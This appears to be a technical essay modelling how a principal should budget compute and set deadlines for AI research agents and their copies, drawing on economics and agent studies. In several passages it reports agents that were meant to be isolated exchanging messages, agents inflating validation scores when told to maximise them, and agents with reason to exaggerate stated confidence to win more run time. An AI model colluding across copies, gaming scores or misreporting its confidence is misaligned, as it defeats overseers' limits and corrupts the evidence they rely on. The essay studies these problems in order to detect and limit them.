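Belief in a project falls with the total work done on it, however many agents share that work. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, prove this for agents that see each other's results. If a project has no success and its odds of being good fall from o₀ to o₁, the work done on it is

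total work = (1/λ) ln(o₀ / o₁)

In the formula, belief depends only on the total work done, so k copies reach a given belief in 1/k of the calendar time. In the running example, an agent's belief falls from 46% to its cutoff of 4.3% after 29.3 agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day. Ten copies do that much work in just under three days.

A deadline on day 29.3 would allow ten copies to do 293 agent-days of work. It would never stop them, because even an agent that starts at 80% and has twice the principal's benefit-cost ratio would want its ten copies to give up after 6.7 days. The principal has to cap the total compute used by all copies and subagents on the project.

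That cap depends on where the copies get their compute. If ten copies divide the compute that one agent used to have, the cap stays at 29.3 agent-days. If each copy has its own full allotment and would keep using it after a success, a good project produces returns ten times as fast while the discount rate stays the same. The principal's cutoff belief then falls from 8.3% to 1.0%, according to the formula that Cripps and colleagues derive for a cooperating team. The pooled cap rises to 51.5 agent-days, which ten copies use up in just over five days.

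The number of runs is a poor measure of compute. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), which describes a system of agents that search for investment signals, notes that K runs of T steps each have only a nominal budget of KT steps. The compute actually used also depends on failed executions, data processing and model calls. In that system, the limit in the agent's instructions is not a strict count of every test the agent runs.

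Copies may also save less time than the formula implies. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), two cooperating Codex agents learning to make a robot prepare toast took 9.2 hours to reach the score that one agent reached in 14.2 hours. That is about two thirds of the time, whereas the formula would give half.

### Choosing the best of many runs

If each run on a bad project has a 2% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success in 50 runs is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 100 runs, it is 87%.

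The principal should draw different conclusions from a success depending on how many other runs she knows about. Suppose a project starts with a 46% chance of being good, and a run on a good project succeeds 10% of the time.

| What the principal knows | Probability that the project is good |
|---|---|
| One run took place and succeeded | 81% |
| 50 runs took place and at least one succeeded | 57% |
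| 50 runs took place and exactly one succeeded | 6% |

A single success in 50 runs is evidence against the project, because a good project would have produced about five. The sliding deadline accounts for this if the principal's counter includes the compute and results of every run. If an agent starts 50 copies and reports only the successful one, her estimate of the project's promise will be far too high.

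Many research tasks produce a score instead of a clear success or failure, and the operator keeps the run with the highest score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a standard approximation for what this gains. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is about

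μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The approximation is somewhat too high for small N. For 50 runs, the exact lead over the average is 2.25σ, or 9 points if σ is 4 points.

Some of that lead is luck. If half of the variance between runs comes from errors in measuring the score, the winning run's lead will shrink by half, from 9 points to 4.5, when the principal tests it on fresh data. She still gains by choosing that run, but reporting its original score would overstate the gain. Additional runs also bring less and less improvement. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 50 separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

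Much of the evidence on how well agents choose among their own results comes from *MLE-bench* (2024), a collection of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments by Toledo and colleagues, the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final entry by its test score. The agents had to rely on validation scores, which they computed on data set aside during development.

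Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked for the cause on 30 of the competitions. When agents divided up the data and reported scores themselves, they ranked on average around the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and had not improved after 72. In the full AIRA2 system, the researchers divided the data once, hid the answers and scored every candidate outside the agent's reach. Its average rank rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72.

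They attribute most of the earlier problem to "lucky" data splits and faulty scoring, not to agents memorising the validation data. Choosing the final entry with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with data the search had not used.

Selection does less damage when the test set is large. For a score such as accuracy, a standard bound used by Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gives the largest error to expect, with 95% confidence, in the scores of M finished candidates tested on n examples:

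√(ln(40M) / 2n)

With 5,000 test examples, this margin is 1.9 percentage points for one candidate and 2.8 points for all 50 together. With 200 examples, the margins are 9.6 and 13.8 points. The bound assumes that the test examples played no part in developing the candidates.

Bertran and colleagues also let agents improve their models step by step on a validation set, telling them only whether each new model beat the previous best. On five classification tasks, the final validation scores differed from scores on fresh data by at most 1.9 points. But when the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

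### What copies have in common

A principal might hope to get a better estimate of a project's θ by asking many copies for it. This works only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of k opinions is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, fifty copies are worth 1.2 independent advisers. That value is only an illustration, but copies have the same weights and learned from the same data, so their estimates of a project's chances should have much in common.

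Repeated attempts also show how much copies' outcomes depend on the task. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won a medal in 16.9% of the *MLE-bench* competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight. If each attempt had independently had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight attempts would have won medals in 77% of them. The figures would fit a simple case in which the model was able to win a medal in only about a third of the competitions, and each attempt at those succeeded half the time. A different model might still succeed where all eight copies fail.

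Shared errors also matter when each copy has its own project. In the running example, if every copy doubles the true odds of success in its estimate, each one's preferred stopping time is 6.9 days too late. Twenty such projects could waste up to 138 agent-days. Among twenty independent researchers, some would be too pessimistic and stop early, so the total time spent would be easier to predict.

Economists have studied several ways a principal can gain from having more than one agent, and some don't require the agents to have independent opinions. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) models identical agents with the same prior who compete for a prize. Each agent bears the cost of its own work, and others can't see how hard it works.

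The obvious contest design is for the principal to announce every success and give the whole prize to the first agent to succeed. But each agent then also learns that the others have failed so far, which makes it more pessimistic about the project. The principal can instead keep results secret until the end and divide the prize equally among all who succeed. An agent that hasn't succeeded then knows that a competitor may already have done so, in which case the project is good and a share of the prize is still available.

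Halac and colleagues illustrate this with two agents and two periods. If the project has a 50% chance of being good and an agent working on a good project succeeds half the time in each period, their formulas imply that the public contest keeps agents working in the second period as long as working costs at most 7.5% of the prize. The secret contest with a shared prize raises that limit to 10.4%.

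This gain depends on the agents having separate interests rather than separate information. Copies that care only about whether the project succeeds would not value a share of the prize, and would tell each other their results.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, 2026) takes an approach that suits copies better. A principal divides a budget among agents according to their e-values, measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 when the agent's project is worthless. If every agent pays an entry cost and receives that cost multiplied by its e-value, an agent with a worthless project gets back no more than it paid, on average. The paper also gives rules that limit the expected share of the budget going to worthless projects. These limits hold however strongly the agents' data are correlated, so they hold for copies.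 But they apply only to averages, so copies with the same flaw may all receive money in the same round.

Bertran and colleagues used copies of an agent to detect inflated results. They gave a fresh copy the training data and a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, but no validation data. If the copy could not reproduce the result, they treated it as suspect. This test caught all 38 inflated results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It works because the copy can't exploit data it doesn't have. An error that comes from the weights, such as a mistaken view of what counts as evidence, could still pass because the original and the copy would both make it.

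| Use of several agents | What it requires | Do copies provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging their estimates of θ | Independent errors | Only to a small extent |
| A contest with secret results (Halac and colleagues) | Separate interests and no sharing of results | Not if they have a common goal |
| Dividing a budget by e-values (Chugg and colleagues) | Valid evidence from each run | Yes, even if their data are correlated |
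| Reproducing a result (Bertran and colleagues) | A copy without the validation data | Yes, if the operator isolates it |

### Free-riding and coordination

Agents that work on the same question may leave the work to each other. In the published version of the team model, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) find that free-riding leads to too little experimentation whenever the agents' choices depend only on the current belief. Each agent spends its own effort, but all of them learn from the result. Near the cutoff, a day's work is worthwhile mainly for what it reveals, and each agent would prefer that another do it.

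For example, if ten agents each have the principal's ratio of 1 and cooperate on a project that starts at 50%, they give up after 46.2 agent-days without a success, which takes less than five days. If each agent considers only its own gains and all of them behave alike, they start to hold back as soon as the belief falls below 48%. Without a success, their combined work approaches 24.0 agent-days, the amount one agent would do alone, but never reaches it because they slow down so much near the end.

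Free-riding can reverse the agents' bias. If the ten agents have twice the principal's ratio, they still do no more than the 30.9 agent-days that one of them would do alone. The principal, who benefits from the whole team's work, would want 46.2. Her agents stop too early even though they value success more than she does, so she needs to set a minimum amount of work instead of a deadline.

The result depends on what agents see and how they respond. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a related model in which agents work harder when they cannot observe each other's effort. When effort is visible, an agent that slacks off leaves the others more optimistic than they would have been, so they do some of the missing work themselves. Hörner and Skrzypacz also report that agents can sometimes reach the efficient outcome if they respond to each other's past behaviour. In *Strategic Experimentation with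 Poisson Bandits*, Keller and Rady find that agents have another reason to work when a success is only partial evidence, because one agent's success can encourage the others to continue.

Copies with a common goal have no reason to free-ride. Each one takes into account what all the copies learn and how many tokens they all use, so together they behave like a single faster agent with the same bias. The theory would apply to copies trained or instructed to save their own tokens, or to finish their own session quickly, while sharing credit for the result. An operator could cause free-riding by rewarding each copy for using fewer tokens.

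Wang and colleagues' teams of ten agents showed no obvious free-riding. Each agent had its own workspace and could post notes on a shared forum. On 8 of 12 tasks, an average team scored higher than the best of ten agents working separately for the same time. But scores fell on all four tasks tested when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Free-riding could explain the drop, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that large groups tend to settle on one solution.

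Copies may also coordinate when the principal doesn't want them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages.

Contact between copies would undermine both the evidence from their reports and the limits on their time. If five copies work separately and each reports a success that is five times as likely on a good project as on a bad one, the odds that the project is good rise by a factor of 3,125. If four of the copies took their result from the fifth, the odds should rise only by a factor of 5. Contact also lets one copy continue where another had to stop. Three copies limited to 29.3 days each could work on the same project in sequence for 88 days without any of them exceeding its limit.

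### Learning about the agent by running it again

An operator can start an AI agent repeatedly from the same files and instructions, with no memory of earlier attempts, and observe what it does under different budgets.

To estimate λ, the principal can run copies on a project she knows is good and record how much compute each needs for its first success. If λ is 0.1 a day, about 39% of the copies should succeed within five days and 63% within ten. After 100 successes, her estimate would have a standard error of about 10%. For tasks with a score, Wang and colleagues collected about 100 runs per task and calculated the expected best result for every smaller number of runs. For example, if five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one run and 7.1 for two.

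The principal can't distinguish the agent's bias from its optimism by when it stops, but she can set a limit without separating the two. She can let the agent stop when it wants to, then have copies continue the abandoned projects. From the share that turn out to be good, she learns the true probability at which the agent gives up. In the running example, if the agent judges its chances correctly, that share is 8.3% when it has the principal's ratio, 4.3% when it has twice her ratio, and 26.7% when it has a quarter of her ratio.

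Among 30 abandoned projects, she would expect to find two or three good ones if the agent had her ratio, and eight if it had a quarter of her ratio. She could therefore detect a strong tendency to stop early, the more harmful bias, with a fairly small trial. Recognising an agent with twice her ratio would take a much larger trial, since 200 abandoned projects would contain about nine good ones instead of 17. Each abandoned project would have to run for another 30 agent-days to reveal 95% of the good ones, so the method suits tasks where successes normally take minutes.

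Running a hundred copies of an agent on one question can establish how often it succeeds on that question, but gives the principal little evidence about how many other questions are promising. To learn that, the principal has to run agents on a range of projects. The principal also has to vary the announced budget separately from the actual one, in case agents behave differently when they expect less time.

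### Parallel and sequential runs at equal compute

In Guo's model, ten agent-days provide the same evidence whether one agent works for ten days or ten copies work for one day. Experiments with research agents contradict this.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on a programming problem. The final scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more spending. A map based on a language model's comparisons of the submitted programs showed five clusters of similar approaches. Most runs stayed close to their early approach.

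Cai and colleagues then tested a remedy on 13 tasks. At three points in the budget, they started four copies of the agent with an empty chat history, let each work for a while, and continued with the best one. At the second and third points, the copies inherited the files produced so far. The table compares this method with others at equal compute. Cai and colleagues' scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

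| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| One long run or the best of four shorter ones (Cai and colleagues) | 0.47 or 0.54 |
| Periodic copying from the best run (Cai and colleagues) | 0.78 |
| One processor or eight with shared results, 144 processor-hours in total (Hambardzumyan and colleagues) | Eight are 7.5 percentile points ahead |
| 100 separate agents or ten teams of ten (Wang and colleagues) | The teams lead on 10 of 12 tasks |
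| One team of 100 or ten teams of ten (Wang and colleagues) | The ten teams lead on all four tasks tested |

Splitting the compute among separate copies usually helps a little, and letting them build on each other's results helps much more. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran eight processors without shared results, performance plateaued at the level a single processor eventually reached. The curve they fitted to the runs with sharing implies that the best use of 144 processor-hours is to run about nine agents for 16 hours each, although four agents for 36 hours each would do almost as well.

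Sequential work can also work well if the agent keeps good records. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 74 experiment cycles over 23 hours that improved its best result 18 times. Removing the shared project files lowered the system's medal rate on an easier version of *MLE-bench* by 32 percentage points. In a separate test of reproducing published papers, a simpler agent that ran for more rounds cost over four times as much per task and scored lower.

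The belief formula assumes that λ stays constant, but a run stuck on a poor approach has a lower chance of success on its twentieth day than a fresh run has on its first. Twenty days of failure by one agent are therefore weaker evidence against the project than failure by several fresh runs using the same total compute. Before abandoning a project, the principal should spend part of the pooled budget on copies that have not seen the first agent's reasoning.

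## What the agent knows, and whether its internals reveal it

A principal gains from leaving an agent free before the deadline only if the agent can judge a project's chances better than she can. Suppose the agent in the running example knows only what she knows, that half of all such projects are good. She would want to stop any project that had not succeeded by day 24.0. If she left the agent free, it would keep working until day 30.9 because its benefit-cost ratio is higher than hers, and her expected gain would fall from 35.8% to 35.0% of the resource's return in safe use. Her best rule is then a fixed deadline on day 24.0, calculated from her own prior.

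### How much the agent has to know

A little private knowledge doesn't change this result. Suppose the agent's starting beliefs are spread evenly around 50%, and its ratio is twice the principal's. Guo's equation for the cutoff type then implies that freedom has no value unless the agent's lowest belief is below one third. An agent whose estimates range only from 35% to 65% would use all 24 days even on its worst project, so its knowledge would never affect when it stops.

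Studies of AI agents usually measure this kind of knowledge with a number called the AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the running example, an agent that knows θ exactly has an AUROC of only 0.70 for telling good projects from bad ones, because one in five projects that start at 80% is bad. If the agent's ratio is R times the principal's, freedom starts to pay when the AUROC exceeds

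0.5 + (R − 1) / (3(R + 1))

| Agent's ratio divided by the principal's | Lowest belief must be below | AUROC must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.77 |

The figures are for an agent whose estimates are right on average. An overconfident agent needs to know even more, because overconfidence works like a higher ratio.

### How well agents predict their own success

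*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. At several points, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, this second agent could read the code but not run it, and afterwards it could inspect the finished change.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
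|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Two of the models were just above the 0.61 that an agent with twice the principal's ratio would need, but with only 100 tasks, the margins of error for both run from about 0.5 to more than 0.7. All three models did slightly worse after seeing the finished work, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raised their estimates. In one case, a model put the chance of success at 45% before the work and named the detail most likely to go wrong. Afterwards it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

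The overconfidence is large enough to matter for delegation. The average estimates after the work correspond to odds between four and twelve times the true odds. An agent this overconfident about research projects would behave like one with at least four times the principal's ratio, even if it valued success as she does. In the running example, her best option would be to give such an agent a fixed deadline.

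*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models act on such estimates. Each model received offers for nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could complete half of the tasks offered and saw the result of each contract it accepted. Every model remained overconfident, but its decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities it stated. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit.

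These results support the assumption in Guo's model that an agent's choices follow from its beliefs. They also suggest that some agents can reduce their losses from overconfidence by seeing their own failures, although Sonnet 3.5 did so mainly by becoming more cautious and got no better at telling which tasks it could do. The experiment used older models with their extended reasoning switched off.

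### Confidence during a long run

In Guo's model, the agent's belief falls predictably while nothing happens and rises when a success arrives. The confidence that AI agents state during a run behaves differently. When Kaddour and colleagues asked about Claude Opus 4.5's chances, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its work to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. An agent that stopped when its confidence fell would have abandoned many runs that would have succeeded.

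In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 programming tasks and estimate their chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) studied longer searches, in which five open-weight models used a web search tool to answer difficult questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal tested exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals in one statistical model did no better than stated confidence alone.

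Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. On the hardest English-language set of questions, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and more than eight times on average. An agent that is confident in its current approach may abandon it ten steps later, so its confidence is a poor predictor of how the run will end.

Even if a principal accurately reads the agent's belief halfway through a run, that belief may be a poor guide to the project, because the agent doesn't yet know which approach it will end up using.

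### Whether the agent's knowledge is private

Even a well-informed agent has no advantage over a principal who can get the same information elsewhere, as she often can in machine-learning research. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose changes to programs for eight past Kaggle competitions. They then had five models predict how each change would affect the score, and compared the predictions with the results of 269 experiments.

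Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best, although it had proposed none of the changes. Its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the actual results, compared with 38% for GPT-6 Astra, and it got the direction of change right 82% of the time. Models were no more optimistic about their own proposals than about others'. A principal could therefore ask a second model to estimate θ before the run and set the deadline accordingly.

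GPT-6 Astra's accuracy varied widely between competitions. Its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in results on one and 2% on another. The researchers had also asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which probably made it easier to predict whether a change would raise or lower the score than if every change had been meant to help.

Whether a human principal knows more than the agent seems to depend on the field. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that a specially trained model predicted the results of AI research better than human experts. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered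 least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence.

An agent like those in *SciPredict* would be a poor candidate for choosing freely when to stop, even if it predicted slightly better than the principal on average, because that freedom helps only if the agent can tell its promising projects from its poor ones.

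### What reading the agent's belief would add

Suppose the agent does know θ, and the principal can read it perfectly. She would stop an agent that starts at 20% about seven days sooner than it stops under the 29.3-day deadline, and let one that starts at 80% run about eight and a half days longer. Her expected gain would rise from 36.2% to 36.8%. She would also no longer need to know the agent's bias, if she could enforce a minimum run time as well as a maximum.

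A reading with errors is worth much less. Suppose the reading is the exact θ for half the projects and a random value between 20% and 80% for the rest, and she can't tell which is which. She should move every reading halfway toward the average of 50%. A reading of 80% counts as 65%, which justifies 30.2 days instead of 37.8, and a reading of 20% counts as 35%.

If she makes this correction and decides every stopping date herself, her gain is 36.0%. That is better than with a fixed deadline but worse than with the cutoff rule, which needs no reading. If she takes the readings at face value, her gain falls to 35.6%, less than with the fixed deadline. Deciding by the reading alone beats leaving the agent free until day 29.3 only once the reading is exact for about two thirds of projects.

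She can do better by using the reading only to choose the deadline and letting the agent stop earlier. The table gives the results for a reading that shows only whether θ is below or above 50%.

| How often the reading is right | Deadline if it says "below" | Deadline if it says "above" | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | Day 29.3 | Day 29.3 | 36.20% |
| 75% | Day 24.4 | Day 30.0 | 36.23% |
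| 90% | Day 20.5 | Day 30.1 | 36.35% |
| 100% | Day 18.2 | Day 30.2 | 36.50% |

A reading of the agent's beliefs that is right three times out of four adds almost nothing here, partly because agents with the poorest projects already stop early on their own. It adds about six times as much if the agent has ten times the principal's ratio, because that agent would use all the time it is given regardless of θ. Reading beliefs is therefore most useful with agents that the principal can't trust with any freedom.

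Overconfidence does less harm when the principal reads the agent's belief than when she delegates to the agent. If an agent always doubles the true odds, she can halve them before setting the deadline, but she can't change when the agent wants to stop. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a simple statistical correction almost eliminated the gap between GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates and its success rate. But the correction can't improve the AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of projects unchanged.

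### When a check is worth its cost

An accurate reading may require an expert review or a series of trial runs, and the principal must decide when to pay for one. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a single decision by a better-informed agent that wants a higher action than the principal does. The principal can pay to verify what the agent knows. If verification is cheap enough, her best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can choose any action below the threshold or, if the threshold constrains it enough, request verification and receive the efficient action.

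In the running example, the threshold becomes a deadline, and the escape clause lets an agent with a promising project ask for more time. Suppose a check reveals θ exactly and uses up a quarter of what the resource returns in a day of ordinary use. The best deadline falls from day 29.3 to day 13.3. An agent whose θ is above 31% can ask for a check, and the principal lets it run for as long as she would want at that θ, which is 32.5 days for an agent at 70%. About four in five agents qualify, and the principal's gain after subtracting what the checks use up is 36.6%, compared with 36.2% under the cutoff rule.

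The deadline can be this short because it no longer has to leave enough time for good projects. An agent at 20% has no reason to ask for a check, because the principal would then learn that its project warrants only 10.1 days.

In this example, the escape clause is worthwhile only if a check costs no more than about 80% of a day's ordinary return. If the resource returns $100 a day, she should pay at most about $80 per check, or 3% of what a 24-day run costs her. An estimate from a second AI model would normally cost much less, but it would be far from exact. A human expert could easily cost more. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research judgement, a human expert's attempt cost about 30 times as much, on average, as one by Claude Opus 5.5.

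When checks cost more, Halac and Yared find in the discussion-paper version that the principal may want to verify only agents that ask for intermediate actions, so an agent could choose a low or very high action without a check. However, if the principal can't commit to inefficient decisions, the escape clause remains the best rule however much checks cost.

An agent that loses nothing by asking may ask for a check even when it doesn't qualify, and the principal would have to pay for it. She could discourage this by ending the run whenever a check shows that θ is too low, but that only works if the agent cares about continuing, an assumption that may not hold for AI agents.

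*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who pays an AI provider according to the quality of its work. The customer first sees a cheap, unreliable evaluation and then decides whether to pay for a better one. The same sequence makes sense for estimating the agent's beliefs. The principal could get a cheap estimate for every project and pay for an expert only when the expert's answer might change the deadline by many days.

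Saig and colleagues also show that a customer who can promise unlimited payments could reduce the cost of checking almost to zero by checking very rarely and paying a huge reward after a good result. Guo's principal makes no payments, so she can't do this. The most she can offer an honest agent is the extra time its project warrants.

### What the principal can read in practice

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, but it depends on how the principal asks. Kaddour and colleagues got lower estimates when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before judging the finished work. With this instruction, the agents gave at least a 70% probability of success to 45% of failed solutions, down from 72%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad solutions, so the instruction did not help distinguish between them. For the other two models, they fell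 more for bad solutions, though the difference could be random.

Training can make stated confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. At each step, the model stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and it earned a higher reward the closer this was to the actual outcome. On recorded attempts, the AUROC of these stated probabilities rose from 0.46–0.58 before training to 0.68–0.85 afterwards.

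The number of steps so far and the length of the output explain part of this improvement. A formula that used only these two numbers, which a principal could get from a usage log, had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more on all three kinds of task and beat the trained model on two of them. After Hathidara removed the influence of both numbers, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

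When Hathidara trained the agent on live household tasks, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. The first ability matters more for Guo's rule, because θ is the agent's belief before work begins. But the household tasks take dozens of simple actions, and nobody has shown that the same training works for research projects that last days.

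The agent's written reasoning can help the principal decide which confidence statements to ignore. Li and colleagues searched it for changes of direction, using 24 patterns such as "let me try a different approach". When they compared the results with human readings of 200 runs, almost every change the search found was real, and it found 76% of those the readers had marked. Stated confidence was a weak predictor of the outcome before the last change of direction and a considerably better one a few steps after it. During a run, though, the principal can't know whether a change will be the last.

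Written records can also show problems that a single probability would not. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, both agents gave up their most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours. A principal who saw this in the logs could have lowered her expectations for the projects days before the agents submitted their papers. The principal reads the reasoning here to learn what the agent expects before it has a result, not to check a finished result against the logs and code.

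With access to the model's internals, she can use more than what the agent writes. The simplest internal signals are the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token. If they are spread over many tokens, the model is uncertain about what to write, which is different from being uncertain about the project. In Li and colleagues' experiments, these signals were less accurate than stated confidence at the end of a run in every combination of model and task.

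A more direct method uses activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers can fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts some outcome from these numbers. *No answer needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025), cited by Barkan and colleagues, uses probes to predict from a model's activations on a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. Such a probe could in principle estimate θ without relying on the agent's report. But a research project depends on many later decisions and experimental results, so a probe that works for single questions may not work for projects.

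### Readings that affect training or budgets

The main objection to using any of these readings is that they may become less reliable once decisions depend on them. If stating higher confidence leads to a longer run, an agent biased toward continuing has the same reason to exaggerate as when the principal asks for θ. Training can produce the same result even if the agent doesn't plan to exaggerate. If the agent is rewarded for successes and longer runs bring more successes, training will favour whatever level of confidence gets it longer runs.

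Hathidara's reward shows both how to prevent this and when prevention fails. If the agent states a confidence of c, its reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p, so honesty is the best policy. Now suppose that higher confidence also earns the agent more time, worth b × c to it. The best statement becomes

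c = p + b/2

With b at 0.2, an agent that is 40% confident would state 50%. The principal could subtract the 10 points if she knew b, but that means knowing how much the agent values extra time, which is close to the bias she was trying to avoid measuring. She can reduce the exaggeration by weighting accuracy more heavily in the reward. In Hathidara's experiments, stated confidence had no effect on how long the agent could work, so they don't show how large the exaggeration would be in practice.

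An internal signal can deteriorate even when nobody trains the agent to change it. Before Hathidara's training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did on all three kinds of task. After training, the probabilities were much more concentrated, and the signal's AUROC fell to 0.40 on the text adventures and 0.43 on online shopping. Both are below 0.5, so the model tended to be more certain of its next words in attempts that failed. A principal who set deadlines by this signal would have given more time to the worse projects after the training.

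One reply to the objection is that the same training made stated confidence more accurate, so training doesn't harm every reading. The effect depends on whether the training rewards accuracy or a particular answer. An agent has a reason to be accurate if it is rewarded when its stated confidence matches the outcome, but rewarding high confidence would make the reading useless.

The principal can also keep one reading out of both training and budget decisions and use it only to monitor the others. If stated confidence rises while the independent reading and the success rate stay the same, the agent has probably begun to exaggerate. But this reading can't improve her deadlines directly, and a signal can become inaccurate even when it is left out of the reward, as the token probabilities did.

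She therefore needs to compare every reading with outcomes again after each model update. She has to let some projects continue even when the reading indicates they are hopeless, because she can't learn whether it was right about a project she stopped. Those extra runs may lose more than the reading gains in cases like the running example, where even a perfect reading is worth only 0.6 of a day's ordinary return per project. This testing is easier to justify for an operator that runs thousands of similar projects, because a small sample can test the reading for all of them.

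## Setting a compute budget from the cutoff

In Guo's model, a good project keeps producing returns for as long as someone works on it. Most tasks that people give to research agents produce a return only once, when the agent delivers a proof or a working program. The operator also buys compute as the agent uses it. Adjusting the model for these two differences gives a budget in dollars.

### One prize, with compute paid for as used

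Let V be the value of a success to the principal and c the cost of a unit of compute. As before, a good project produces a success at rate λ per unit. When the probability that the project is good is p, another unit of compute brings an expected pλV and costs c, so the principal should stop when

pλV = c

Guo's principal continues past this point, but here a success ends the project, so learning that the project is good has no further value. The belief p also falls until a success arrives, so once a unit of compute is not worth using, no later unit will be.

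The cutoff belief is therefore c/(λV). The budget is the amount of compute that brings the belief down from θ to this cutoff:

B = (1/λ) ln[θ/(1 − θ) · (λV − c)/c]

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the project is not worth starting. The last fraction is the benefit-cost ratio η from Guo's model, with V in place of h and c in place of s.

This model adapts Guo's, and Guo's optimality proof does not carry over without further argument. The principal's gain still depends only on the expected compute spent on a good project and on a bad one. But a success now ends the project, which changes the pairs of values a plan can reach, so showing that no other menu does better than a cap would take a new proof. The formula gives the right budget when the principal knows θ, and the same reasoning gives the best single cap when she doesn't.

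Suppose a project has a 20% chance of being solvable, the agent finds one solution per $1,000 on a solvable problem, and a solution is worth $20,000. With compute measured in dollars, c is 1 and λV is 20, so the principal should stop when p falls to 5%. The budget is 1,000 × ln(0.25 × 19), or about $1,560. An agent that values a solution three times as much would spend about $2,690.

| Budget | Chance of a solution | Expected spending | Principal's expected gain |
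|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 5.2% | $292 | $745 |
| $1,560 | 15.8% | $1,404 | $1,754 |
| $2,690 | 18.6% | $2,339 | $1,389 |

With the best budget, the principal spends about $8,900 on average for each solution. Just before the cutoff, she gets solutions at a rate of one per $20,000, which is exactly V, the value of a solution to her. To decide whether to raise the budget, she needs to compare V with the cost of additional solutions, because the average cost can be below V even when a larger budget isn't worthwhile.

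If only the agent knows θ, the principal has to choose one cap for all projects. Suppose she considers every θ between 0 and 40% equally likely, and the agent again values the prize three times as much as she does. The equation for the cutoff type then gives 9.6%, and the best cap is about $1,835.

| Arrangement | Principal's expected gain per project |
|---|---|
| No cap | $1,710 |
| Every project runs until it succeeds or has cost $1,560 | $1,750 |
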